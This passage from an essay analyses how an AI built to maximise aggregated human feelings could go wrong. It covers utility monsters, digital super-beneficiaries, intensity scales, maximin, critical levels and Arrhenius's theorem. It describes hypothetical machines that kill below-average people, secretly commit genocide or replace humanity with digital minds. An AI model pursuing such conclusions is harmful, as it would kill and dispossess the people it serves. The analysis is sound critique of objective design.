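This also makes large populations less reassuring. People may never differ naturally by a factor of 90,000, but the relevant limit for an optimiser is how far technology can push one brain. Shulman and Bostrom give some reasons to think human pleasure is well below its possible maximum. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of anything repeated. They also suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while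 no single meal or mating affects its reproduction as much.

The evolutionary argument is speculative, and Shulman and Bostrom note that radical changes to a human brain might require a lot of resources or destroy the person's identity. An optimiser would take the resources into account because using them leaves fewer to distribute, but it would ignore the loss of identity unless that lowered somebody's signal.

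### If the total includes digital minds

The proposal is to aggregate human feelings, but a careless definition of who counts could include other minds. Suppose the designers tell the machine to count anything that can report how it feels. The machine could then run software designed to report great happiness instead of operating on humans. The definition would include such software whether or not it felt anything. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, but don't rule out artificial consciousness.

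If some digital minds do feel, the problem is closer to Nozick's. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, because they consider "utility monster" pejorative. They list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, some of which don't require unusually intense feelings. For example, digital minds could need fewer resources. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds could also run faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

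Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, people should transfer everything to such beings once they exist, and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful to them. Diminishing returns wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Under the formula above, everyone keeps some resources when g is greater than 0, but that share may be less than a real person needs to survive.

Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend that outcome. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They estimate that it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world vastly richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of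 it would be a hundred times today's total.

A person choosing between moral theories has good reason to take that compromise. But a machine that only maximises the total would reject it, because giving digital minds 99.99% produces a smaller total than giving them everything. Designers who wanted the compromise would have to build the human share into the machine's objective or protect it with a rule that the machine couldn't trade away. Shulman and Bostrom recognise a similar difficulty in human politics, where the harder task is keeping such an agreement in force once digital minds outnumber and outpace people.

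### The charge of suicidal compassion

*Suicidal Compassion*, an opinion essay published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, attacks this line of thought. It argues that if AIs can experience more pleasure per watt than humans, maximising total wellbeing could mean replacing humanity with them. It describes the proposed division as leaving humans to live "in a terrarium". Its main objection is that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the human share. Utilitarians who had to choose between ensuring human survival and preserving a chance of vast AI happiness might then risk human extinction.

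The essay also claims that utilitarians in AI companies are a threat to humanity, but its evidence for this is weaker. It relies partly on marriages, shared housing and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It also cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction.

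A utilitarian could answer that how well humans live matters more than the size of their share, and that a small fraction of an enormous economy might support excellent lives. Utilitarians also have a strong reason not to risk something as irreversible as extinction, because it is uncertain whether AIs can feel and whether adding up wellbeing is right at all. But if digital minds can feel, ignoring them could be a catastrophe, since a policy that always put humans first would allow any amount of digital suffering for a trivial human benefit.

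This is a reasonable defence of utilitarians, who can doubt their theory and hold back from its extreme conclusions. It doesn't defend building a machine to maximise a total, because the machine would follow the theory to those conclusions unless its designers built in some allowance for doubt. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) likewise distinguishes a machine built to implement one ethical theory from a human who supports the same principles. The objection is therefore stronger against the machine than against the people the essay criticises.

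The essay's alternative is to give more weight to the wellbeing of those to whom one is more closely connected. The designers could instead keep digital minds out of the total by having the machine count only a fixed list of living humans. This would remove any reward for creating super-beneficiaries, but the machine could still turn someone on the list into one. It might copy Chen's mind into a computer and run it a thousand times faster, giving him a thousand years of experience in each calendar year. If the designers accepted the copy as Chen and added up everything he felt, the machine could again raise the total by giving him most of what the others need.

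## Weighting by intensity and favouring the worst off

The total rule adds people's signals unchanged. Designers could instead apply a function f to each signal before adding, for either of two reasons. They might think the scores don't measure feelings accurately, because the step from 8 to 9 is a much larger change in feeling than the step from 2 to 3. Or they might accept the scores but think that a gain matters more for someone who is badly off.

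Suppose each extra point means the underlying feeling is twice as strong. Under policy P, the scores of 9, 7 and 2 for Ana, Ben and Chen become 512, 128 and 4, for a total of 644. Under policy Q, their scores of 6, 7 and 4 become 64, 128 and 16, for a total of 208. P led by one point on the original scores and now has more than three times Q's total. Moving from P to Q raises Chen's score from 2 to 4, which adds only 12 to the total, but lowers Ana's from 9 to 6, which subtracts 448.

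Taking the square root of each score favoured Q. But designers who accept the doubling and also want to help the badly off must treat a score of 9 as 512 before taking the root. P still wins, with a sum of 35.9 against 23.3 for Q. A logarithm would undo the doubling and restore P's original one-point lead, and only a function that curves more sharply than a logarithm would favour Q. So even designers who care mainly about Chen need to know how strong a feeling each score represents.

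### How widely feelings range

Gómez-Emilsson (2019) argues in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* that people's ratings compress an enormous range of feeling. He starts from Weber's law, which holds that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it is a large enough fraction of the original. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. One explanation is that the senses compress the stimulus before anyone feels it. For pleasure and pain, he prefers the explanation that the feelings themselves grow by multiplication and people are bad at telling strong ones apart.

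Much of Gómez-Emilsson's evidence comes from people who devised pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt got stung by more than 80 species of insect and rated the pain from 1 to 4. He said ten honeybee stings, rated 2, equal one harvester ant sting, rated 3. At that rate, a 4 would be a thousand times as painful as a 1. The instructions for a scale that patients use to rate cluster headaches, which are extremely painful, describe a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. Gómez-Emilsson also quotes Dostoevsky, who seems to have had ecstatic epileptic seizures. A character in *The Idiot* claims one would gladly give up ten years of life for a few seconds of such bliss.

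These accounts imply different functions. On the headache scale, each extra point multiplies the pain by about 1.6, assuming the factor is constant, so a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1. Schmidt's factor is ten. Ten years contain about 300 million seconds, so Dostoevsky's character, taken literally, values a second of bliss at tens of millions of ordinary seconds. His statement is a poor guide to how steep f should be, although people do talk this way about overwhelming experiences.

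Gómez-Emilsson and Percy turned the claim into a testable hypothesis in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). They propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. They tested this with the survey Gómez-Emilsson had reported in 2019, which asked online workers to describe their most painful and most pleasurable experiences and to estimate how many times more intense the most intense was than the second most intense. After they removed 13 suspected bots, 97 people remained.

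The median answer was two, for both pleasure and pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that about six more steps of that size would cover a hundredfold range, but nobody asked respondents how many such steps there are. The gap between a person's two most extreme experiences could easily be larger than the gaps between ordinary ones, so it is risky to assume the same gap down the whole scale.

The answers also clashed with the same people's scores. Someone might score two experiences 9 and 8, a ratio of 1.1, and then describe the first as twice as intense. The stated ratio was larger than the score ratio for 88% of respondents on pleasure and 86% on pain. This could be because the top of the scale compresses large differences. But people may also use "twice as bad" loosely, and the researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have exaggerated.

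In 2019, Gómez-Emilsson admitted the survey's "lack of scientific rigor." The survey didn't specify whether people should compare minutes or months, or physical or emotional pain. Nineteen people named their father's death among their worst experiences and nine named a kidney stone, and it's unclear what a ratio between those two would measure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations, in which a distribution with a long upper tail matched the answers better than a bell curve. But they first rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the test compared the shapes of the distributions, not the size of the ratios.

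Other pain research gives the hypothesis some support. *Assessing Pain Research* reports ample evidence that people don't perceive pain linearly, and criticises most questionnaires for forcing answers onto a linear scale. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* describes a less common scale, the Labeled Magnitude Scale, on which a number twice as large seems to mean twice the intensity. It puts barely detectable pain at 0.014, weak pain at 0.061, strong pain at 0.354 and the most intense sensation imaginable at 1. The most intense sensation is therefore rated about 70 times as intense as barely detectable pain, and nearly two-thirds of the scale lies above "strong", though the position of the top depends on what people can imagine.

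*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* offers a compromise, a "kinked" scale. Its points are roughly equal up to about 8, and each point above that covers far more feeling. This would fit the evidence that job satisfaction predicts quitting in a roughly straight line, because few people feel anything close to agony or ecstasy about their jobs. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest checking whether a policy still looks good if the climb from 8 to 10 is as large as the climb from 0 to 8. Ana's 9 would then count as 12, and P's lead over Q would grow from one point to four.

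They also answer the objection that a hundredfold range only reflects how finely one divides the scale. They imagine raising someone's pain very gradually and counting each increase the person notices. A mind with a wider range would notice more increases. But this fits poorly with the 2019 essay, in which stronger feelings must change more before anyone notices. If every noticeable step were a 10% increase, a tenfold range would contain about 24 steps and a hundredfold range about 48, only twice as many for a range ten times as wide.

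A range wider than tenfold therefore seems plausible, especially for pain, but the evidence doesn't come close to fixing the function.

### What a steep scale would do

The uncertainty matters because the machine's choices depend heavily on the factor. Suppose it can either lower one person's pain from 10 to 9 or lower each person's pain in a group from 5 to 4.

| Each point multiplies the pain by | People in the group for the two options to tie |
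|---|---|
| Nothing (evenly spaced points) | 1 |
| 1.6 (the headache scale) | 10 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 10 (Schmidt's factor) | 100,000 |

With the headache scale's factor, a machine that could help either twenty people in moderate pain or one person in agony would help the twenty. If each point doubled the pain, it would help the person in agony first. Gómez-Emilsson argues that if a few extreme experiences contain most of the world's suffering, preventing them should come before most other ways of doing good. Many people would accept that conclusion without any theory about scales.

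Weighting by intensity is less appealing when applied to pleasure. Suppose ten people all score 0, and each of 20 units of resources raises one person's score by a point, up to a maximum of 10. If the points are evenly spaced, every way of using all the units gives a total of 20. If a score of 0 counts as 1 and each point doubles the feeling, giving everyone two units produces a total of 40, while raising two people to 10 and leaving eight at 0 produces 2,056. The machine would make two people ecstatic and give the others nothing, even though nobody converts resources more efficiently than anyone else.

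Some researchers decline to choose weights for different intensities. Welfare Footprint, which estimates how much pain farmed chickens endure at each level of intensity, calls such weights "still riddled with limitations" and prefers to report each level separately. People can use such a report to rank many policies, because one policy often causes less pain than another at every level. But a machine that maximises a single number needs the weights from the start.

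### Hibbard's case for maximin

Designers who want to favour the badly off could go to the extreme of considering only the worst-off person. In 2005 Hibbard recommended this for superintelligent machines, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. He thought they would want the greatest freedom compatible with everyone else's, and a distribution of wealth that makes the worst-off people as well off as possible.

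Hibbard argued that people are similarly ignorant of what life will be like once machines start designing better machines. He compared maximin to parents who concentrate on the child who needs them most. He also thought maximin would prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which most people benefit from oppressing a few.

The argument from ignorance is the weakest of these. Neither Harsanyi's impartial observer nor Rawls's people know who they will be, yet the observer chooses the highest average and Rawls's people guard against the worst position, so ignorance alone doesn't settle which choice is right. Hibbard's argument also involves ignorance about what the future will be like. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid catastrophes, but it doesn't follow that the machine should ignore everyone except the unhappiest person within each possible future.

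The point about majorities is stronger. Suppose oppressing one person lowers their rating from 0.5 to 0 and raises every oppressor's from 0.9 to 1. The average rule permits this when there are more than five oppressors. If the machine averages the square roots of the ratings instead, at least fourteen are needed. A more sharply curved function that stays finite at 0 would raise the number again, but a large enough majority would still outweigh the victim's loss. Maximin forbids the oppression however many oppressors there are.

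### One person who absorbs the resources

Maximin has its own version of the utility monster, a person who gains very little from resources instead of very much. Suppose ten people share 100 units and each person's signal rises in proportion to what they receive. Nine of them gain one point per unit, and the tenth, Faye, gains only a tenth of a point per unit. The lowest signal is highest when all ten are equal, so Faye must receive ten times as much as each of the others. She gets about 53 units, the others get about 5.3 each, and everyone's signal is about 5.3. With equal shares, the others would each have had a signal of 10 and Faye a signal of 1.

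If Faye gained only a thousandth of a point per unit, she would get 99% of the resources and everyone's signal would be about 0.1. The machine would take nearly everything from the other nine people to raise her signal less than a tenth of a point above its level under equal shares.

Suppose nothing can help Faye, whose signal stays at 1. The minimum can't rise above 1, so the machine can't raise its score by helping the other nine unless they would otherwise fall below her. It would rate a world where they all score 10 the same as one where they all score 1. Hibbard wrote in 2005 that "inconsolably unhappy people" could stop machines from serving anyone else, but he hoped that a superintelligence would be able to console anybody.

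In a large population, the lowest signal might not belong to an unhappy person. If eight billion people felt exactly the same and each sensor had a small, normally distributed error, the lowest reading would typically be more than six standard deviations below the true value. A superintelligence built to raise the lowest signal would then direct its efforts to the person whose sensor had the largest downward error.

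By 2006, Hibbard was proposing that the machine average people's happiness and give unhappiness extra weight. In his later book, Hibbard wrote out maximin as equation 7.14, which replaces the average of everyone's ratings of a future with the lowest rating:

u(z′) = the smallest u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) for any person d in the list D

He then rejected it. He thought it politically unrealistic, because even the most progressive societies don't refuse to help everyone except the least contented. It also couldn't cope with people who are inconsolably dissatisfied or who die. He chose a compromise, equation 7.15:

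u(z′) = Σ f(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))) / |D|, summed over every person d in D

Here f is a strictly increasing, concave function that maps each rating between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range. Hibbard compares it to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare.

He doesn't specify f any further, and many functions fit his description. If the ratings are a tenth of the running example's scores, the square root puts Q ahead and satisfies his conditions for every rating above 0. The function f(u) = u(5 − u)/4 also satisfies them, but it puts P ahead. Hibbard acknowledges that the choice of f determines how much protection minorities receive, so equation 7.15 leaves the main decision about priority to the designers.

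### How much curvature it takes

Moral philosophers call the view behind equation 7.15 prioritarianism. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) credits it to Parfit and defines it as the view that making someone better off is more valuable the worse off they are. A prioritarian considers how badly off Chen is in absolute terms, not the gap between Chen and Ana. Because f always rises, a machine could never improve its score merely by making Ana worse off.

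Giving priority to low signals doesn't necessarily send more resources to the people who have them. Suppose f(s) = s^(1−p)/(1−p), or ln s when p is 1, where a higher p means greater priority. Dividing the 100 units between Faye and the nine others then gives these results.

| Rule | Faye's units | Faye's signal | Each other person's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Square root (p = 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11.0 |
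| Logarithm (p = 1) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| p = 2 | 26 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| p = 5 | 41 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Minimum | 53 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Under the square root, a point for Faye counts for more than a point for anyone else, but each unit gives her so few points that she gets only a ninth of an equal share. The logarithm divides the units equally, however efficiently each person turns them into points. Only functions that curve more sharply than the logarithm give her more units than the others. A designer who chose the square root because it sounds egalitarian might not expect the machine to give disabled people a smaller share in situations like the one Sen described.

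Another way to soften maximin is to break ties by the second-lowest signal, then the third-lowest, and so on. If nothing can help Faye, the machine then moves on to the next person. But if she gains even a thousandth of a point per unit, the machine still puts her gains first.

A more technical objection is that the square root's ranking depends on where the scale starts. Adding just one point to everyone's score, as a survey that ran from 1 to 11 would, puts P ahead. Prioritarians can reply that zero marks the level at which a life or a moment is neither good nor bad, so it isn't arbitrary. They then have to find that level, and the square root is still undefined for scores below it.

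The function f(s) = −e^(−ks), where k is a positive constant, avoids this problem. Adding the same amount to everyone's score multiplies every term by the same number, so the ranking never changes. The function also works with negative scores. However, designers can stop the ranking from depending on where zero is set only by making it depend on the size of a point. With k at 0.1, the running example favours Q, but halving everyone's scores, as a scale from 0 to 5 would do, switches the result to P.

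### Counting suffering for more than happiness

Hibbard proposed in 2006 to weight unhappiness more strongly than happiness. In the simplest version, a machine would leave positive signals unchanged and multiply negative ones by a weight, such as 2. Unlike a smooth concave function, this weighting changes slope abruptly at zero.

The outcome can depend on where the bend falls. If 5 is neutral in the running example, the signals are 4, 2 and −3 under P and 1, 2 and −1 under Q. Doubling the negative signals gives totals of 0 for P and 1 for Q, so Q wins. If 2 is neutral, no signal is negative and P wins by 12 to 11.

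The case for the extra weight rests on intuitions that Sotala and Gloor collect. One is that nothing can make up for suffering as bad as torture, however many other people are happy. A classical utilitarian disagrees, and holds that equal numbers of happy and miserable lives cancel out. Another intuition, which has roots in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, is that happiness is simply the absence of suffering. On this view, a pleasure feels valuable because it displaces thirst, boredom, worry and craving for something better. Someone absorbed in their work or in meditation lacks nothing, even without intense pleasure.

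These intuitions are about value, and designers should distinguish them from the claim that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. If the scores already reflect that difference in intensity, any extra weight needs a moral reason, because otherwise the machine counts the same intensity twice.

The strongest objection to giving happiness no weight is that people regularly accept pain for the sake of happiness and don't seem to be making a mistake. In Gómez-Emilsson's survey, for example, 16 people listed childbirth among their most painful experiences, and 41 listed the birth of their children among the most pleasurable. A machine with that objective would have to count the pain of childbirth as a pure loss unless it prevented worse suffering. It would also rank a world without feeling above one in which billions of people lived in bliss and one of them pricked a finger,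 and it would count everyone's painless death as complete success.

A weight of 2 avoids these results because enough happiness can still outweigh pain, but this means that enough happiness can also make up for torture. Some people therefore give absolute priority only to suffering above a threshold. But then a second of pain just above the threshold outweighs a century of pain just below it. A powerful optimiser can also nearly always find something that makes torture-level suffering slightly less likely, so in practice it might never pursue anything else.

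Defenders can also say that they oppose killing people against their wishes. Sotala and Gloor describe a view on which such killing is bad in itself. This is a reasonable position for a person, but a machine that maximises a function of affective signals won't take wishes into account unless its designers add something besides the signals to its objective.

### What people gain by feeling more

People who knew that their feelings affected what resources they received would have a reason to change what the machine measured, and the rule determines which changes would help them. Under the total rule, people benefit from appearing to gain a lot from the option they prefer. Chen could report 0 under P and 10 under Q instead of 2 and 4, which would give Q a lead of 23 to 16. If Ana responded by reporting 10 and 0, the totals would tie at 17. If each extra point doubled a score's value, a one-point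 lie at the top of the scale would change the total far more than a one-point lie at the bottom.

Under maximin, people can gain by appearing miserable. Ana's true score under Q is 6, but if she reported 1, the minimum under Q would fall below Chen's 2 under P. The machine would then choose P, which benefits the person who is already best off.

Self-reports are the easiest signal to exaggerate. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* suggests asking people how their friends would describe them, or adding questions whose answers researchers can check for exaggeration. Such questions might identify people who habitually exaggerate, but someone lying for money could answer them without exaggerating. People can also smile, groan or change their tone of voice on purpose. They have less direct control over heart rate and sweating, though exercise or a frightening thought will raise both. Brain activity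 is probably even harder to fake directly, but a person who dwells on a painful memory may feel real distress, which the scanner would record.

No sensor can stop people from changing what they really feel to get more from the machine. Under the total rule, people could train themselves to be thrilled by whatever it was handing out. Under maximin, they could refuse treatment for depression or stop practising the habits that help them stay calm. Parents might raise their children to feel things intensely. Even if the machine measured everyone's feelings correctly, it would be rewarding people for becoming volatile or remaining unhappy.

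Hibbard confines everyone's rating to the range from 0 to 1, so no liar or utility monster can contribute more than one point. The harm this kind of limit does depends on how widely feelings range. Suppose a treatment can bring one person from −100 to −50, or bring each of three people from −10 to −5. The true gains are 50 and 15. If the designers cut off every signal at −10, the person in agony counts as −10 before and after the treatment. The machine therefore calculates no gain from helping them and treats the other three.

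Setting the limit at −100 would let the machine register the agony, but it would also let anyone willing to lie report −100. If the worst pains are only about ten times as intense as the mildest, designers can set a tight limit without losing much information. But if the range is as wide as Gómez-Emilsson thinks, a tight limit would understate the suffering he most wants to relieve.

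## Incentives to create and remove people

The function f determines how a machine divides its resources among people who already exist. A machine that can also create or remove people could raise its score that way, which may take fewer resources than making anyone happier.

### Removing people with low scores

Under policy P, Ana, Ben and Chen score 9, 7 and 2, for an average of 6. If Chen dies and the machine stops counting him, the average rises to 8. If Ben dies as well, it rises to 9, although nobody has become happier. Removing anyone who scores below the average raises it, which can put someone else below the new average. The incentive to remove people ends only when everyone left has the same score. Maximin has a similar problem, since removing Chen and then Ben raises the lowest score from 2 to 7 and then to 9.

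Ana and Ben would presumably grieve for Chen, but his death would lower the average only if they lost more than two points each. The machine could also hide his death from them. Aliman and Kester describe a machine with the goal of making all people flourish that secretly carries out a genocide, until the few people left in later generations, who don't know about it, all flourish.

Whether the total is safer depends on where the scale puts zero. With the original scores, removing Chen lowers the total from 18 to 16. If 5 is the neutral score, the three people count as 4, 2 and −3, and removing him raises the total from 3 to 6. His death would then improve the machine's score, even though his life is the same in both cases.

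The incentives also depend on whether the machine counts only people alive at a given moment or adds up each person's whole life. Suppose Chen has lived 40 years at a score of 2 per year and would live another 40 at the same score. Killing him cuts his lifetime sum from 160 to 80, which lowers both the total and the average over everyone who ever lives. A machine that uses lifetime sums therefore has no reason to kill someone merely for being below average. It can still gain by killing people whose remaining years it expects to add up to less than zero. If it maximizes the average, it can also gain by preventing the births of people whose lifetime sums would be below average.

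### Smart's painless weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with the example of a ruler who has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle would require the ruler to use it.

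Smart applied the same reasoning to individual killings. By this reasoning, a painless murder would benefit the victim by sparing them future toothache and illness, and even a slightly painful one would usually prevent more suffering than it caused. The grief of relatives and the breakdown of social order would count against murder, but Smart suggested that a state could control these effects by licensing it. In the running example with 5 as neutral, only Chen is suffering under P. His death and his recovery would score equally under an objective of minimising suffering, so a machine with that objective would choose whichever it could bring about more reliably.

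Popper had two other principles, which Smart summarised as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". Smart granted that these might rule out his "benevolent world-exploder". But he thought the reason to oppose tyranny, even when it is benevolent at first, is that it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if the explosion had killed everyone.

Knutsson (2017) responds that total utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering, has equally disturbing implications. He quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who in 1984 described a "Replacement Argument" that total utilitarians can't object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. Knutsson adds that the replacements could be genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. If they were even slightly happier in total, the theory would imply that killing everyone is better,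 even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering.

Maximising the total score and minimising suffering can lead to different choices about replacing people. Suppose a machine could kill Ana, Ben and Chen, whose scores of 4, 2 and −3 add up to 3, and create ten people who score 5 and five who score −4. A machine that maximised the total would do this, because the total would rise to 30. Suffering would rise from 3 to 20, so a machine that minimised suffering would leave the three alive if replacement were the only alternative. But it would prefer to kill them and create nobody, which would end the suffering.

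Knutsson thinks killing to prevent something worse is less objectionable than killing to bring about more happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone about to commit murder. People tend to accept such killings, but the victims in Smart's scenario aren't attacking anyone, and most of them want to live.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, so they don't help much in choosing between the two. He has proposed new counterexamples that he thinks affect only the negative version. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that classical utilitarianism faces analogous counterexamples that are worse. The dispute is about which theory is more plausible, but an engineer doesn't have to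 choose either, and an objection that applies to both is a reason not to build a machine that maximises either one.

Utilitarians also reply that killing is unlikely to be the best act in real life. This is a good reply when the killer is a human, who would probably cause fear and pain and might get caught. It is much weaker when the killer is a superintelligence that could avoid all of this.

### How many people a machine would create

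Suppose a machine shares resources R equally among n people, and each person's affect is

s = ln(x/x₀)

where x = R/n is each person's share and x₀ is bare subsistence, the amount that brings someone to a score of 0. The total is then

W = n × ln(R/(n x₀))

The derivative of the total score with respect to n is ln(R/(n x₀)) − 1, which is zero when everyone has a score of 1. Each person then has e times subsistence, or about 2.72 x₀.

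The machine stops there because adding another person lowers the others' combined score by about one point, however many of them there are. The newcomer takes about x/n from each of them, and each loses about 1/n of a point. Adding the newcomer therefore raises the total only if the newcomer scores more than 1. *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* makes the related point that the first resources given to each new person are "essentially wasted" because they only bring that person up to zero.

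If R is 1,000,000 x₀, the total is highest with about 368,000 people, who each score 1. Sharing the same resources among 1,000 people would give each a score of 6.9, but the total would be only 6,900. If those 1,000 people already existed, the machine would create about 367,000 more, and the original people's scores would fall from 6.9 to 1.

Greater wealth wouldn't help them, because doubling R doubles the ideal population and leaves everyone's score at 1. In a crowded world, the machine could raise the current total by killing people whose lives are better than neutral. If 700,000 people shared the resources, they would each score 0.36, for a total of about 250,000. Killing almost half of them would raise the total to 368,000.

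The average is highest when one person has everything and scores 13.8. Renström and Spataro's *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism* finds a similar contrast in a model of an economy that changes over time, where the total rule makes the population grow as fast as possible and the average rule as slowly as possible.

A critical level can produce an intermediate result. This is a threshold c that a new person's welfare must exceed before adding that person counts as an improvement. The machine subtracts c from each score before adding:

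W = n × (ln(x/x₀) − c)

A newcomer still lowers the others' combined score by about one point, so the best population is now the one in which everyone scores 1 + c.

| Rule | People | Share of each, in multiples of subsistence | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 368,000 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Critical level of 1 | 135,000 | 7.39 | 2 |
| Critical level of 2 | 49,800 | 20.1 | 3 |
| Critical level of 5 | 2,480 | 403 | 6 |
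| Average | 1 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

In this model, designers who choose a critical level, c, also choose a population size. For example, to get about 1,000 people, they would set c at 5.9.

The results also depend on people needing a minimum amount of resources. If there were no minimum and each person's affect were the square root of their share, the total for n people sharing resources R would be √(nR). The total would keep growing as the machine added people, while each person's score shrank towards zero. Real people need food and space, so Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, treats the question as one of finding the best population within real constraints, which rule out a quadrillion blissful people living on Earth at once. But a powerful machine could loosen some constraints, for example by creating people who needed less.

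### The Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984 Parfit described the same problem without any limit on resources and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the total rule, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ten billion people at 9 total 90 billion and a trillion people at 0.1 total 100 billion, so the rule ranks the larger population higher.

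*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) describes two ways a life could be barely worth living. It might contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh its agonies, or consist of mild satisfactions such as working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that Parfit wanted to account for cases in which a choice changes who is born. If a woman should have a treatment for her child's sake, then it seems another woman should postpone her pregnancy for a similar benefit, even though she would then have a different child. Judging outcomes by the total amount of whatever makes life worth living captures this idea, because it ignores whose life it is. But it also allows a larger number of people to make up for each of them having a worse life.

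Even people who don't start by ranking populations by their total score can reach the Repugnant Conclusion in small steps. Suppose ten people score 9. Adding 1,000 people at 0.1 doesn't seem to make things worse, because their lives are worth living and the original ten lose nothing. The total is now 190. Giving all 1,010 people a score of 0.3 then seems like an improvement, because it raises the total to 303 and makes everyone equal. But a small population with excellent lives has now become a large one with poor lives, and similar steps can make it larger and its lives poorer. Arrhenius concludes that anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to reject one of the two kinds of step.

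These arguments compare complete worlds and leave out how one might turn into another. Aliman and Kester note that people already living in the larger world might find the smaller one more repugnant, because reaching it could require them to die out or be killed.

### Why the alternatives are also unappealing

The average rule ranks ten billion excellent lives above a trillion poor ones, but Parfit rejected it because of what it implies about very bad worlds. If tyrants tortured almost everyone, but any new children would suffer slightly less than their parents, then under the average rule people should have those children. For example, adding a million children who score −9 to a million people who score −10 raises the average to −9.5.

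The average rule also implies that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose one person has a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5. By the average rule, it is therefore better to add the person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing.

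Ng proposed a compromise that behaves like the total for small populations and like the average for large ones. It multiplies the average by the sum 1 + k + k² + …, which has one term per person, with k between 0 and 1. In the same example with k at 0.9, the value is about 92 after adding the two happy people and about 94 after adding the unhappy person, so the compromise has the same flaw of ranking the unhappy person's addition higher.

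The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed another compromise. It adds up the scores of lives worth living, counting the highest fully and multiplying the second highest by a fraction k, the third by k², and so on. With k at 0.5, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one person at 14 and another at 4 are worth 14 + 2 = 16. The rule ranks the second distribution higher even though it is less equal and has a lower total. Sider rejected the rule for this reason.

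A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives barely worth living subtract from the score. But if that level is 2, adding 100 people with welfare 1 lowers the score by 100, while adding ten people with welfare −7 lowers it by only 90, so a machine that had to choose between them would create the ten miserable people.

A critical level can also count against a change that benefits everyone who already exists and creates only lives worth living. With c at 5, a hundred people at 3 are worth −200. If they had 200 children and everyone then scored 4, the total would be −300. The machine would prevent this, even though the parents would be better off and the children's lives would be worth living.

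### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius's theorem shows that these failures are not due to a lack of ingenuity. He considers theories that rank every possible population solely by people's welfare, and proves that no such theory can satisfy three conditions and avoid three conclusions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
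- **Addition.** If it is bad to add a group of people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger group who are even worse off.
- **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number n, adding n people with very good lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
- The theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion.
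- It must avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, which is that a population can be better than an equal one of the same size despite being unequal and having lower average welfare.

The proof leads through five worlds. The scores here are only illustrations, and the sizes of the groups depend on the theory.

1. Everyone scores 0.2.
2. The population is the same size. Some people score 9 and the rest score 0.1, and the average is below 0.2.
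3. The people at 9 in world 2 exist alongside one person at −0.1.
4. Some of the people at 9 remain, while the others and the unhappy person now score 0.4.
5. The people at 9 in world 4 exist alongside a large crowd at 0.3, and the population is the same size as in world 1.

World 1 is at least as good as world 2 because otherwise the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion would hold. World 2 is at least as good as world 3 because otherwise it would be better to add one bad life than many good ones. World 3 is at least as good as world 4 by the priority condition, if the group losing its high scores is the right size.

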